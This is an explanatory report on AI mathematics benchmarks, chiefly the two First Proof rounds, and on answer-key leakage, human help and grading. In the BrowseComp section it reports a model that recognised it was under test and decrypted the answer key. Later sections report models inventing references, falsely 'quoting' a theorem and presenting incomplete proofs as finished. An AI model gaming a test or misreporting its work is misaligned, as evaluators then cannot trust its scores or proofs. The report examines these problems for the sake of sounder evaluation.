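Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* reports that the best score on the original set by late November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2's 35.7%, or 25 challenges. GPT-5's 5.7% is the best comparison, because Artificial Analysis runs the original set without an agent harness. Much of the increase must come from better models, but the questions had been public for about a year, so training on similar material may also have contributed.

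The CritPt team has since released a revised version, also with 70 challenges. In this version, models can run code, but on a computer without internet access. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes five attempts per challenge, which the CritPt team's server still marks. It also describes a harder subset of 40 challenges.

A private answer key can also hide mistakes, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. CritPt's server makes them even harder for outsiders to find than most tests do, because a developer whose model lost a point to a wrong official answer would see only a slightly lower total.

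### An answer key within the system's reach

OpenAI took a more convenient approach with BrowseComp, which tests whether AI agents can find obscure facts on the web. It published the questions and answers together in encrypted form. Anyone can download the set and score a system themselves, so the means of decrypting it has to be available too. The encryption keeps the plain text off web pages, where a company collecting training data might copy it by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to read the answers.

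In 2026, while Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. The OECD lists this as an AI incident in *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written summary.

The effect on the score was small. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check found 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent runs, a category that covers leaked answers in general. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent result, Anthropic found three more cases and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

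These corrections depended on Anthropic searching its own records for the problem. The recovered answers were correct, so someone who saw only the final answers would have had no reason to suspect anything. The first version of Anthropic's check also missed some cases.

BrowseComp's encryption keeps answers secret only if the system under test behaves like a search engine's crawler, which copies what it finds without trying to decrypt it. That is no longer a safe assumption for agents that can browse, write programs and recognise a test. The key must be out of the system's reach, not just well hidden. First Proof met this condition during its first week because only the organisers had the key. A grading server meets it only if the system can't get into the server, which is a good reason to run models offline where the test allows it.

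### Leaks through the test queries

Testing a commercial model also exposes the questions to its provider. The normal storage limit for First Proof's trial chats was three days at Google and 30 days at OpenAI. By the team's reading of the terms, however, Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, and OpenAI could keep a chat beyond 30 days if it had removed the link to the user.

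The team chose not to follow up on the models' answers, which helped keep its solutions out of the chats, since a tester who corrects a wrong proof types in part of the right one. But a company that noticed the questions early could still have started work on them weeks before anyone else. Stored queries are a bigger problem for tests that stay private for years, because a company could collect the whole set of questions.

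The usual remedy is *zero data retention*, a provider's promise not to store the text a customer sends. It is much better than 30 days of storage, but outsiders can't check that a company has deleted the text. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that such arrangements still require trust, and that an honest mistake could put private questions into a later model's training data.

The same paper proposes running the test inside an *enclave*, a computing environment isolated by hardware. The company supplies its model and the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither can see the other's input. Only the overall scores come out, and both parties then shut the enclave down. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in a similar environment at Google.

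An enclave would suit a test like FrontierMath, which has short answers that a program can mark. It fits First Proof less well, because referees have to read the proofs, so the proofs have to leave the enclave along with any score. Internet access is another difficulty. A model that searches the web for a lemma sends part of the question to a search engine, and the model provider's promise not to store data doesn't cover the search engine's records.

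## The same ten problems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind: what counted as autonomous

A mathematician can help a system solve a problem even when the solution is withheld, so First Proof restricted human help. The organisers wrote on the project's website that people must not supply any of the mathematics or help the AI isolate the core of the problem. Feng and colleagues, who entered Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, quote the rule and raise two cases that it doesn't clearly settle. A reviewer might ask the system to clarify a technical point, as journal referees often do, or an expert might pick the best of several attempts.

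The organisers did not enforce the rule in the first round, so each entrant had to interpret it. OpenAI reported five probable solutions to the ten questions, and Google DeepMind reported six. Both companies had experts choose among finished proofs, but at OpenAI people also intervened between attempts.

### OpenAI's week with an unfinished model

OpenAI used a model that it was still training. James Lee, a researcher there, tried it on the questions the weekend after their release. It solved Questions 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. OpenAI estimated that later versions solved at least three more as training continued, including Question 6 and, two days later, Question 4.

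OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the supervision as limited and gives these examples:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt.
- After getting feedback from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
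- For some questions, they chose the best of a few attempts.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time, one minute after the deadline and too soon to have copied from the official solutions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. According to The Sociable, he called the work a "side-sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Within a week, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI concluded that its answer to Question 2 was wrong. It also wrote that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

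According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI did not feed the model proof strategies. This is compatible with OpenAI's own account if the model had come up with all the strategies that staff suggested retrying. But somebody still had to recognise which ones were promising. If a model has tried eight approaches and only one can work, a person who points to that one spares it further work on the other seven. Mathematicians can often identify the right approach without being able to finish the proof themselves.

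Outsiders can't tell how much the suggestions mattered. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers kept no clear records of the transcripts, and calls their prompting "rule-breaking". OpenAI later published example prompts, but the examples only simulate what its staff had typed. It also developed a way to prompt the model without human intervention, but by then had tested it on only one of the proofs.

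The total of five is also hard to interpret because the model changed during the week. OpenAI's account doesn't show that any single version could solve all five problems, and each new version gave the staff another chance to try problems that earlier versions had failed to solve.

### How Aletheia produced its answers

In their earlier paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues explain why its checker is separate from the component that writes proofs. They had found that a model can detect flaws it missed while writing a proof when it checks the finished proof separately from the reasoning behind it. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may reward models for guessing or bluffing, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

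For First Proof, the procedure had four steps:

1. The team pasted each question into Aletheia without changing a word.
2. Aletheia went through its usual cycle of writing, checking and revising.
3. A fixed prompt told Gemini 3 Deep Think to review the proof like a journal referee and mark it correct, fixable or wrong. The model rewrote fixable proofs, and the procedure discarded wrong ones.
4. The team collected the finished documents and gave them to mathematicians to judge.

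Feng and colleagues use "no human intervention" to mean that nobody edited a proof or replied to the system during this process. They did not even ask it to explain passages they could not follow.

Aletheia offered no answer to Questions 1, 3, 4 and 6. It produced one answer to Question 3, which the review step discarded, but otherwise it either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. The team designed it to give up in this way because experts have little time to check answers, and many would probably accept fewer answers if they were more reliable. OpenAI, by contrast, published all ten of its attempts and now expects about half of them to be correct.

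The amount of compute varied a lot between questions. Every answer took more than Aletheia's earlier solution to Erdős problem 1051, which used a different base model. Question 7, which Weinberger had once listed as open, took about ten times more than the team had seen on any previous problem. The proof-writing component needed much longer to produce a candidate, and the checker sent work back more often. Feng and colleagues report compute only as multiples of the Erdős run, so readers can't compare it with what OpenAI used.

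### Two agents and one score

DeepMind's total of six came from two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Agent A used the February 2026 model behind Gemini 3 Deep Think, and agent B used a Gemini model from January. The results below are OpenAI's own estimates and, for Aletheia, the verdicts of the mathematicians that the team consulted:

| Question | OpenAI | Aletheia, agent A | Aletheia, agent B |
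|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | Not claimed | Seriously flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
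| 9 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

Agent A solved four questions and agent B solved five, counting the disputed answer to Question 8. The total of six is based on the better answer to each question, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge they chose using their own expertise.

They made those choices before the official solutions came out, and all six held up in the later assessment. For Question 7, they made agent B's answer their first choice even though they guessed it was wrong. It had arrived late, and they lacked the expertise to check it. On Questions 2, 5 and 9, they ran agent B only on the last evening and did not read its answers before the deadline, so human choice between the two agents could have mattered only on Questions 7, 8 and 10.

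The team had also started a third agent, which used more computing power, but stopped it to save money after it had answered Questions 2 and 9. All the answers to those two questions were correct, so the extra attempts didn't affect the total. Readers know about these attempts only because Feng and colleagues disclosed them, and their account is much more precise than OpenAI's "a few attempts."

### How the experts arrived at six

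For each question, the team consulted at least two academic mathematicians, some of whom had part-time links to Google. It counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. This was more lenient than the First Proof rules, which called for exact statement numbers in citations. Many of Aletheia's proofs cited a paper without identifying the theorem. This was the only fault in the answer to Question 2, where it affected two citations.

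The experts agreed on the chosen answers to five questions but split over Question 8, about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. Three outside specialists approved agent B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at the company had doubts, so the team gathered more opinions until it had seven. Five people accepted the proof, but one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field called it incomplete.

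None of the seven experts found an error. The weakest part was the step that extends the smoothing from the corners along the edges, which is also where the public models had failed. Most experts found parts of the argument vague, and they disagreed about whether filling in the details would be a minor revision. A larger panel would probably not have settled this, because the disagreement was about what "minor revision" meant.

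Quick judgements were unreliable. The team e-mailed the organisers its verdicts on nine answers from agents A and B, and later changed three of them, one against Aletheia and two in its favour. Experts had approved agent A's answer to Question 8 after a brief look, but found gaps in important places when they read it more closely. The changes in Aletheia's favour were to agent B's answer to Question 7 and agent A's answer to Question 10, which the team had marked wrong because of a misunderstanding with one expert.

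The automatic review let errors through, including one in agent A's answer to Question 7. The proof relies on the Euler characteristic, a number that for a surface made of flat pieces equals corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point of the cube's surface with the opposite point pairs up all the corners, edges and faces, so the Euler characteristic must be even. Agent A applied this principle to a manifold that may need infinitely many pieces, in which case there is no finite count to divide in half. The review marked the proof as fixable and rewrote it, but the error remained. Using the same prompt, the review also approved agent B's answer to Question 5, which misread the question, and agent A's answer to Question 8, which had gaps.

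Later AI checkers also had trouble with this proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats agent A's answer as invalid and agent B's as valid. Its researchers tested whether a checker based on GPT-5.4 could find agent A's real error. They first removed a second argument that depended on the first and stated an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated, because the checker might otherwise have objected to something else. So they also had to decide what the system should look at.

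### Objections to the DeepMind entry

Feng and colleagues disclosed enough to answer several objections, including that people wrote the review prompt after the questions were public and could have put hints in it. The published prompt contains only general advice, such as to look for unstated assumptions and check the citations, and the team used it on every question.

Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that he had received the team's e-mailed answers before the deadline, which addresses a second possible objection, that the answers might have drawn on the official solutions. Because a file was mislabelled, the e-mail contained agent B's answer to Question 10 but not agent A's more efficient one. Agent B's answer was also correct, so the total doesn't change.

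The objection that DeepMind chose its own judges is harder to dismiss. The team published its raw prompts and outputs and linked to public discussions of the answers, so other mathematicians could check the work, but the people who built the system still decided whom to ask and what counted as a minor revision.

They also describe the work as a limited study that does not represent Google's collective efforts on First Proof. Readers therefore can't tell from this paper whether other teams at the company tried the questions and did worse.

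### Entries that people openly directed

Many other entrants worked closely with their models. Howlett reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations that mathematicians had checked. Lauren Williams asked about such entries, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

Corneli (2026) is open about the human role in *A First Proof Sprint*. A human "dispatcher" assigned work to several copies of Claude, which wrote the proofs, and to OpenAI's Codex, which criticised them. The systems drafted answers to all ten questions in under two hours, and Corneli spent most of the next two days having those answers repaired. The models processed about 1.76 billion tokens in 50 hours, though about 95% of that was stored text they reread.

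At first the project seemed to have solved all ten problems. By the end, Corneli considered six mathematically settled, though the checks on two of these were incomplete, and the other four partly or conditionally answered. On Spielman's question about light sets in graphs, the human gave the model what Corneli calls a "coaching intervention", but the finished proof covers only complete graphs, a fairly easy case.

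At least two of the six settled answers are wrong. On Question 1, Corneli argues that shifting the random field does not change which events have probability zero, but Hairer and Peroni proved that it does. The proof for Question 7 is an attempt to construct a manifold of a kind that Weinberger and his colleagues showed can't exist. Human direction therefore doesn't always make a result better, though it does make the result harder to attribute to the AI.

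Armstrong and colleagues also found that a single prompt was not enough. They mostly followed up by asking a stuck model to think of new strategies and assign several agents to them, or by telling a model that had presented a proof to look ruthlessly for gaps. They often had to ask for this check because the models kept presenting proofs as finished too early. Asking a second model to examine the proof worked well, and models could find mistakes in proofs they could not have produced themselves.

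They reported AI solutions to Questions 3 and 10 but were still checking them. Neither company had claimed a solution to Question 3. They reasonably argue that the failure of one prompt doesn't show that AI can't do research mathematics. But when an AI succeeds after many prompts, it may have depended on the human help. Some of that help would be easy to automate, since a program could request an audit after every proof, much as Aletheia's checker does. Deciding that a model is stuck would be harder to automate. In one run, the model kept launching new agents for hours until the researchers stopped it by hand.

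Feng and colleagues include a human-guided result of their own. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff gave Question 10 to the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, generated several answers, and asked the model to compare and combine the two strongest. The resulting method was as efficient as agent A's and took far less computing to produce. On this question, human selection seems to have replaced some of Aletheia's repeated checking and revision.

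### Six kinds of intervention, from least to most help

First Proof's rule treats the following interventions differently:

1. *Choosing a prompt beforehand.* The rule allows this if the prompt is general. DeepMind's review prompt would work for almost any theorem, but a prompt for Question 4 that named a useful inequality would supply an idea.
2. *Restarting.* This is also acceptable if the reason has nothing to do with the mathematics, such as a crash or a fixed schedule of runs. Someone who restarts the system because the proof looks wrong is judging its answer, as in the next two cases.
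3. *Selecting outputs.* The rule does not clearly forbid this, because the chosen proof still contains only the system's ideas. Both companies did it.
4. *Saying that an error exists.* This adds no mathematical idea either, but the person has to know that the proof is wrong. A request to check every proof again, right or wrong, gives nothing away.
5. *Locating the error.* This usually breaks the rule, because it tells the system which step is the difficult one. OpenAI's requests to expand parts of a proof come close, since experts had given feedback first. Feng and colleagues think an answer could still count as autonomous after a request for clarification, provided that the full transcript is public and observers agree that the request contained no mathematics. They admit that only an expert would know what to ask about.
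6. *Suggesting an idea.* The rule plainly forbids this. OpenAI's suggested retries are a harder case if the ideas came from the model, but telling it which of its strategies to pursue probably helps it isolate the core of the problem, which the rule also forbids.

Selecting outputs and reporting errors can raise a system's success rate much more than the rule's wording suggests. Suppose a system proves a theorem in 30% of independent attempts. An expert who reads five attempts and keeps any correct one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An expert who only says "wrong, try again" up to four times gets the same 83% if each new attempt also has a 30% chance of success. Neither expert has contributed any mathematics, but the success rate has almost tripled. Feng and colleagues call the advantage from selection "potentially huge" and say that it has little to do with the AI's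 own ability.

Sorting an intervention into one of these six kinds requires knowing what the person typed and what they had read beforehand. Abouzaid and colleagues later described the autonomy of first-round entries as "Not verified". For the second round, they ran the systems themselves.

### DeepMind's levels of autonomy

The three grades of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed shortly before the First Proof deadline are modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They are for research results in general. Each grade has a letter, which goes with a number for mathematical significance:

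| Level | Source of the core mathematics | DeepMind's example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People, with a minor contribution from AI | A paper on arithmetic volumes whose authors could have written the AI's part themselves |
| C, collaboration | People and AI, both in an essential way | A paper on networks for which Aletheia outlined the main argument and people worked out the proofs |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI, without essential human intervention | A paper on constants called eigenweights, for which people asked the questions and wrote the text |

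The numbers run from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 is A1, and the eigenweights paper is A2. This scale is useful because calling a result "autonomous" can make it sound impressive even when it is easy. But level 2 covers most papers that professional mathematicians publish, so two A2 results can differ greatly in difficulty.

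The letters depend heavily on what "essential" means. Separating H from C requires judging whether the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves, and they have reasons to answer either way. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians can now get more publicity by overstating what the AI did.

They also discuss a result in which talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution. They would label it H, even if the research might not have happened without the AI. By the same reasoning, a result could still be labeled A if a human remark led the AI to the key idea. Under First Proof's rule, such a remark would probably count as forbidden help.

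By these definitions, Aletheia's First Proof answers belong at level A and Corneli's at level C. OpenAI's could belong at either level, depending on how much the suggested retries mattered.

A letter describes one finished result and gives no success rate. The eigenweights paper came from a larger set of research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

Feng and colleagues also proposed "human-AI interaction cards", short tables that list what the human and the AI each contributed. Their card for First Proof has only two human entries, the original question and the review prompt. It leaves out the human choice between the two agents' answers, although neither agent scored more than five on its own.

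## First Proof, second round: the organisers run the systems themselves

In First Proof's second round, from March to June 2026, the organisers tested AI systems themselves instead of relying on entrants to describe their own work, as they had in February. They collected ten problems from other mathematicians, ran four systems on them and had 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, and the best single system gave passing answers to six.

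Four members of the first-round team, Abouzaid, Srivastava, Ward and Williams, were the editors, and a new non-profit foundation oversaw the work. In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues call the new set a benchmark, a label the team had declined to use for the first ten questions.

### Choosing the problems, March to May

Seventeen outside mathematicians contributed the final ten problems. Each problem had to require some nonstandard insight and have a complete proof that had never appeared in public. The proof could be at most eight pages long, up from five in the first round. Contributors promised not to show their problems to any AI system except under the organisers' controls, and not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September.

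Before the test, the authors also wrote statements on what was new in their proofs, how the proofs worked and how hard the problems were. The statements recorded their opinions before they could know the results, because it is tempting to decide that a problem was easy once a machine has solved it.

In the last week of April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The queries went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, under zero data retention. The organisers could not get GPT-5.5 Pro on these terms, so they left it out of the screening, but it later became the main model in three of the four systems they tested.

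Gilbert, a contributor, describes the screening in *First Proof, Second Proof*. There were about 20 candidate problems. Under zero data retention, the models did not search the web, and they invented some references. Contributors reworded their problems to get the best results from the models, and one found that the models could solve his once he phrased it suitably.

The organisers report that they discarded two problems at this stage. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. The screening models solved none of the ten problems the organisers kept.

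An expert suggested by the problem's author then refereed each human solution, and some authors revised theirs. One such referee is a fairly light check, but the errors in FrontierMath show why the organisers needed to check the human solutions before grading any others.

### Running the systems, 28 May to 1 June

The organisers accepted four entries:

- *ProofCouncil*, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, is a harness built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. One copy of the model writes a proof and another criticises it. The writer can also consult a "council" of GPT, Gemini and Claude models, or ask an agent to run calculations.
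- The *UCLA Moonshot Harness* also uses GPT-5.5 Pro.
- *GPT-5.5 Pro* entered by itself, with one prompt that OpenAI supplied for all ten problems.
- *Momus*, from Princeton, is a harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each system, the organisers rented a new machine from Amazon's cloud service, copied over the code and the ten problems, and started the run. The machine could call the AI models and fetch some material, such as research papers, from the internet, but it accepted incoming connections only from the operator. When the program finished or 24 hours had passed, the organisers collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down.

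Most of these rules address a specific doubt about the first-round entries:

| Rule | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| The organisers start the run and collect the answers | Entrants may have coached the system |
| Each system gets one shot, with no further interaction | An expert may have asked for another try or picked the best of several answers |
| The machine is new and closed to outsiders | Somebody may have left notes on it or logged in to help |
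| The run ends after 24 hours | Developers may have used the week to improve the model or restart it |
| Every model is publicly available | A company may have used a model that nobody else can try |
| The organisers publish the code and logs | The harness may contain hints, or someone may have intervened without saying so |

The requirement that models be public excluded some of the strongest candidates, including Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to know what mathematicians could actually use. The results therefore don't measure how good the best AI systems were in June 2026. Kevin Barreto of Cambridge, who runs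 his own informal tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the laboratories' internal models to be included.

Abouzaid and colleagues describe the autonomy of the systems as "near-guaranteed". They do not explain the "near", but outside help was possible in at least two ways. The models ran on their providers' computers, so the organisers saw only the inputs and outputs. A company that recognised the questions could in principle have had its staff, or a stronger model, answer them, though there is no sign that any did. A harness could also have used its internet connection to get help from a person, although this would have been risky because the organisers were about to publish the code.

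The organisers intervened slightly, without supplying any mathematics. They tried to fix small formatting errors that stopped answers from compiling, and they obtained GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 on a separate retry.

### How the referees graded

The organisers recruited three referees for each problem from names that its authors had suggested. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees knew that AI had written the answers but not which system. On 4 and 5 June they met at Harvard, where two or three of them read each answer. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then turned the reports into one of four verdicts:

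1. *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
2. *Minor revisions*: the answer has a few errors that are easy to correct.
3. *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
4. *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two count as a pass, so the result depends on whether a referee calls the revisions minor or major. The experts had disagreed about the same distinction in February when judging one of Aletheia's proofs. For answers with a mathematical error or gap, the organisers now told referees to call the revision minor only if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

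This still requires judgement, but everyone is judging the same thing. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 had the right approach, but one referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair it, which counts as a major revision. On Problem 8, the referees argued over whether ProofCouncil's answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection, but either verdict meant it failed.

The organisers told referees that a correct and comprehensible answer should get at least "minor revisions", which counted as a pass, however poor its exposition or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was right or nearly right, and some passing answers would have been unacceptable as papers. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7, for example, passed even though its referees agreed that it fell below publication standard.

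### Results

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Möbius bands | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Weighted coin tosses | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Maps between boxes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices from trees | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
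| 7. Matchings | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

The most impressive answer was to Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random curve can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The curve is fixed at both ends. Heat-like smoothing flattens it, noise shakes it, and it gets a sharp push wherever its height is exactly zero. The push is so abrupt that the classical methods don't apply, and a 2011 paper had described one natural route to the answer as apparently out of reach. The problem's three authors needed four to five weeks and expertise from two fields to solve it.

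ProofCouncil proved that the pattern is unique, using a different argument from the human proof. It showed that if an event has probability zero in the long-run pattern without the push, it also has probability zero for the curve with the push after any positive time. This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, though they thought the writing could have been better.

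GPT-5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof of Problem 5, but it cited a theorem as holding for every starting curve when the theorem holds only for almost every one. The whole difficulty of the problem was in getting from almost every curve to every curve. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

On Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, no system came close. The problem asks for limits on how a four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another without enlarging any two-dimensional area. The four systems failed in different ways:

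- ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature, then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality that it could not justify. It said clearly that the proof was incomplete.
- The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- GPT-5.5 Pro "quoted" a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.
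- Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. If you double every length in them, one side grows 16-fold and the other 32-fold, so they can't hold at every scale.

OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged the invention. It told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", and in this round a false proof scored no worse than an admission of failure.

Problem 3 shows that a pass need not be a full solution. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and each has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, for example, because with three coins of equal weight, at least two must land heads to reach a weight of 0.4, and that happens only 35.2% of the time.

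Nobody knows all the values of p for which the statement holds. The human authors proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil did not find that connection, but it showed that the statement fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for p = 1/k and for a new family, p = 2/k with k at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions. There was no complete answer to compare the work with, so they credited it for mathematics that was correct and partly new.

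The authors' estimates of difficulty were a poor guide to which problems the systems would solve:

| Problem | Human effort, by the authors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A few hours | 4 |
| 1 | Several days | 3 |
| 4 | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| 10 | Two or three weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 |
| 5 | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 | Four to five months | 2 |

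Two systems solved a problem that had occupied two mathematicians for months, but none solved Guth's. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, though not necessarily harder. The ETH team's own investigation found that the systems lacked one unexpected idea on some of these problems, and on others had the right outline but could not complete the details.

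### Six or seven for ProofCouncil

ProofCouncil received six passes in the verdicts. Its developers, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), report the same number in *ProofCouncil*, listing Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In October, however, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had reached nine in the third round by solving two more problems than before, which implies that it had solved seven in the second round.

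The extra problem is probably Problem 6. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers made the harness run past its time limit. GPT-5.5 Pro's own answer to that problem was essentially flawless, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on all the others. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 without the server errors.

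Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* offers another explanation. It gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro four to five because some answers were near the pass mark. The published verdicts don't fit this very well, since neither of ProofCouncil's next-best answers, to Problems 8 and 10, was close to passing. Six is the right count for the harness's one-shot run, and seven is a reasonable guess at what it would have scored with a working connection.

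Momus had worse technical problems. Its developers reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timing fault that corrupted the runs. Its single pass is therefore weak evidence about the harness or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the harnesses bought

| System | Passed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours, excluding Problem 6 |
| Momus | 1 | $1,014 (estimated from list prices) | 7.8 hours |
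| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| UCLA | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |

The UCLA harness gave passing answers to the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. It made more progress than GPT-5.5 Pro on Problem 8 and less on Problem 10. The evidence that a harness improved on its base model therefore comes from ProofCouncil's answers to Problems 3 and 5.

Those are real gains, but the organisers ran each system only once. ProofCouncil's budget would have paid for about 27 runs of GPT-5.5 Pro on the whole set, and some of these runs might also have solved Problem 3 or 5. A person or program would then have had to find the correct proof among 27 candidates, which is a large part of what a harness is for.

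ProofCouncil's critic was useful but unreliable. The harness normally gives its critic a memory of earlier drafts, then uses a fresh copy to check any proof the first one accepts. On Problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted the proof at seven stages, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. The human referees agreed with the fresh critic. But on Problem 8 the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected, and on Problem 3 it never accepted the answer that they passed.

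Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the Problem 8 answer. It identified roughly the right weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recommended major revisions. It did not agree with high confidence that the central claim was unproved until it had read the referees' reports.

This is a reason for caution about a later, higher score. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, from a team that includes many of the UCLA harness's developers, reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems, including Problem 4. However, an AI model judged the answers, one pass was for a partial result, and the runs included continued searches. Ansatz's ten passes can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six until experts have graded the proofs under the same rules.

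ProofCouncil's incomplete answer to Problem 4 cost $951, more than its answer to any other problem. Abouzaid told Scientific American that he worried about grant proposals that budget large sums for computation from technology companies. The reported costs also exclude the work of the 30 referees, and Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the answers were to check.

### Problem 2: a new proof from an old one

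Giving a strip of paper a half twist and taping its ends together makes a Möbius band. This is easy with a long strip but impossible with a very short one. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved this in a paper published in 2025.

The limiting shape is a strip of three equilateral triangles of height 1, alternately pointing up and down. Each triangle's sides are 2/√3 long, and the strip's average length is one and a half sides, or √3. Folding along the two shared edges stacks the triangles and brings the ends of the strip together as a Möbius band requires. This exact shape isn't allowed because the layers would occupy the same place, but slightly longer strips can avoid this.

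For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with a band of flat triangles that may be distorted. In each triangle, the edge along the border of the band must get shorter and the other two edges must get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, which means showing both that no band shorter than √3 works and that bands arbitrarily close to √3 do.

Schwartz chose these rules so that his published theorem would not apply directly. A system would have to either find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and translate it. In his statement before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years, as he had. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

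ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro all produced correct solutions, and all three followed Schwartz's proof. The key step in that proof is to find two straight segments across the band that end up in the same plane and at right angles, like the strokes of a T. ProofCouncil's answer used his term "T-patterns" and his labels B, T, D and H, and in places followed his paper line by line without citing it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited work from 1930 and 1962, but not Schwartz. GPT-5.5 Pro followed his argument in the first half of its solution but cited him only as background for the second half.

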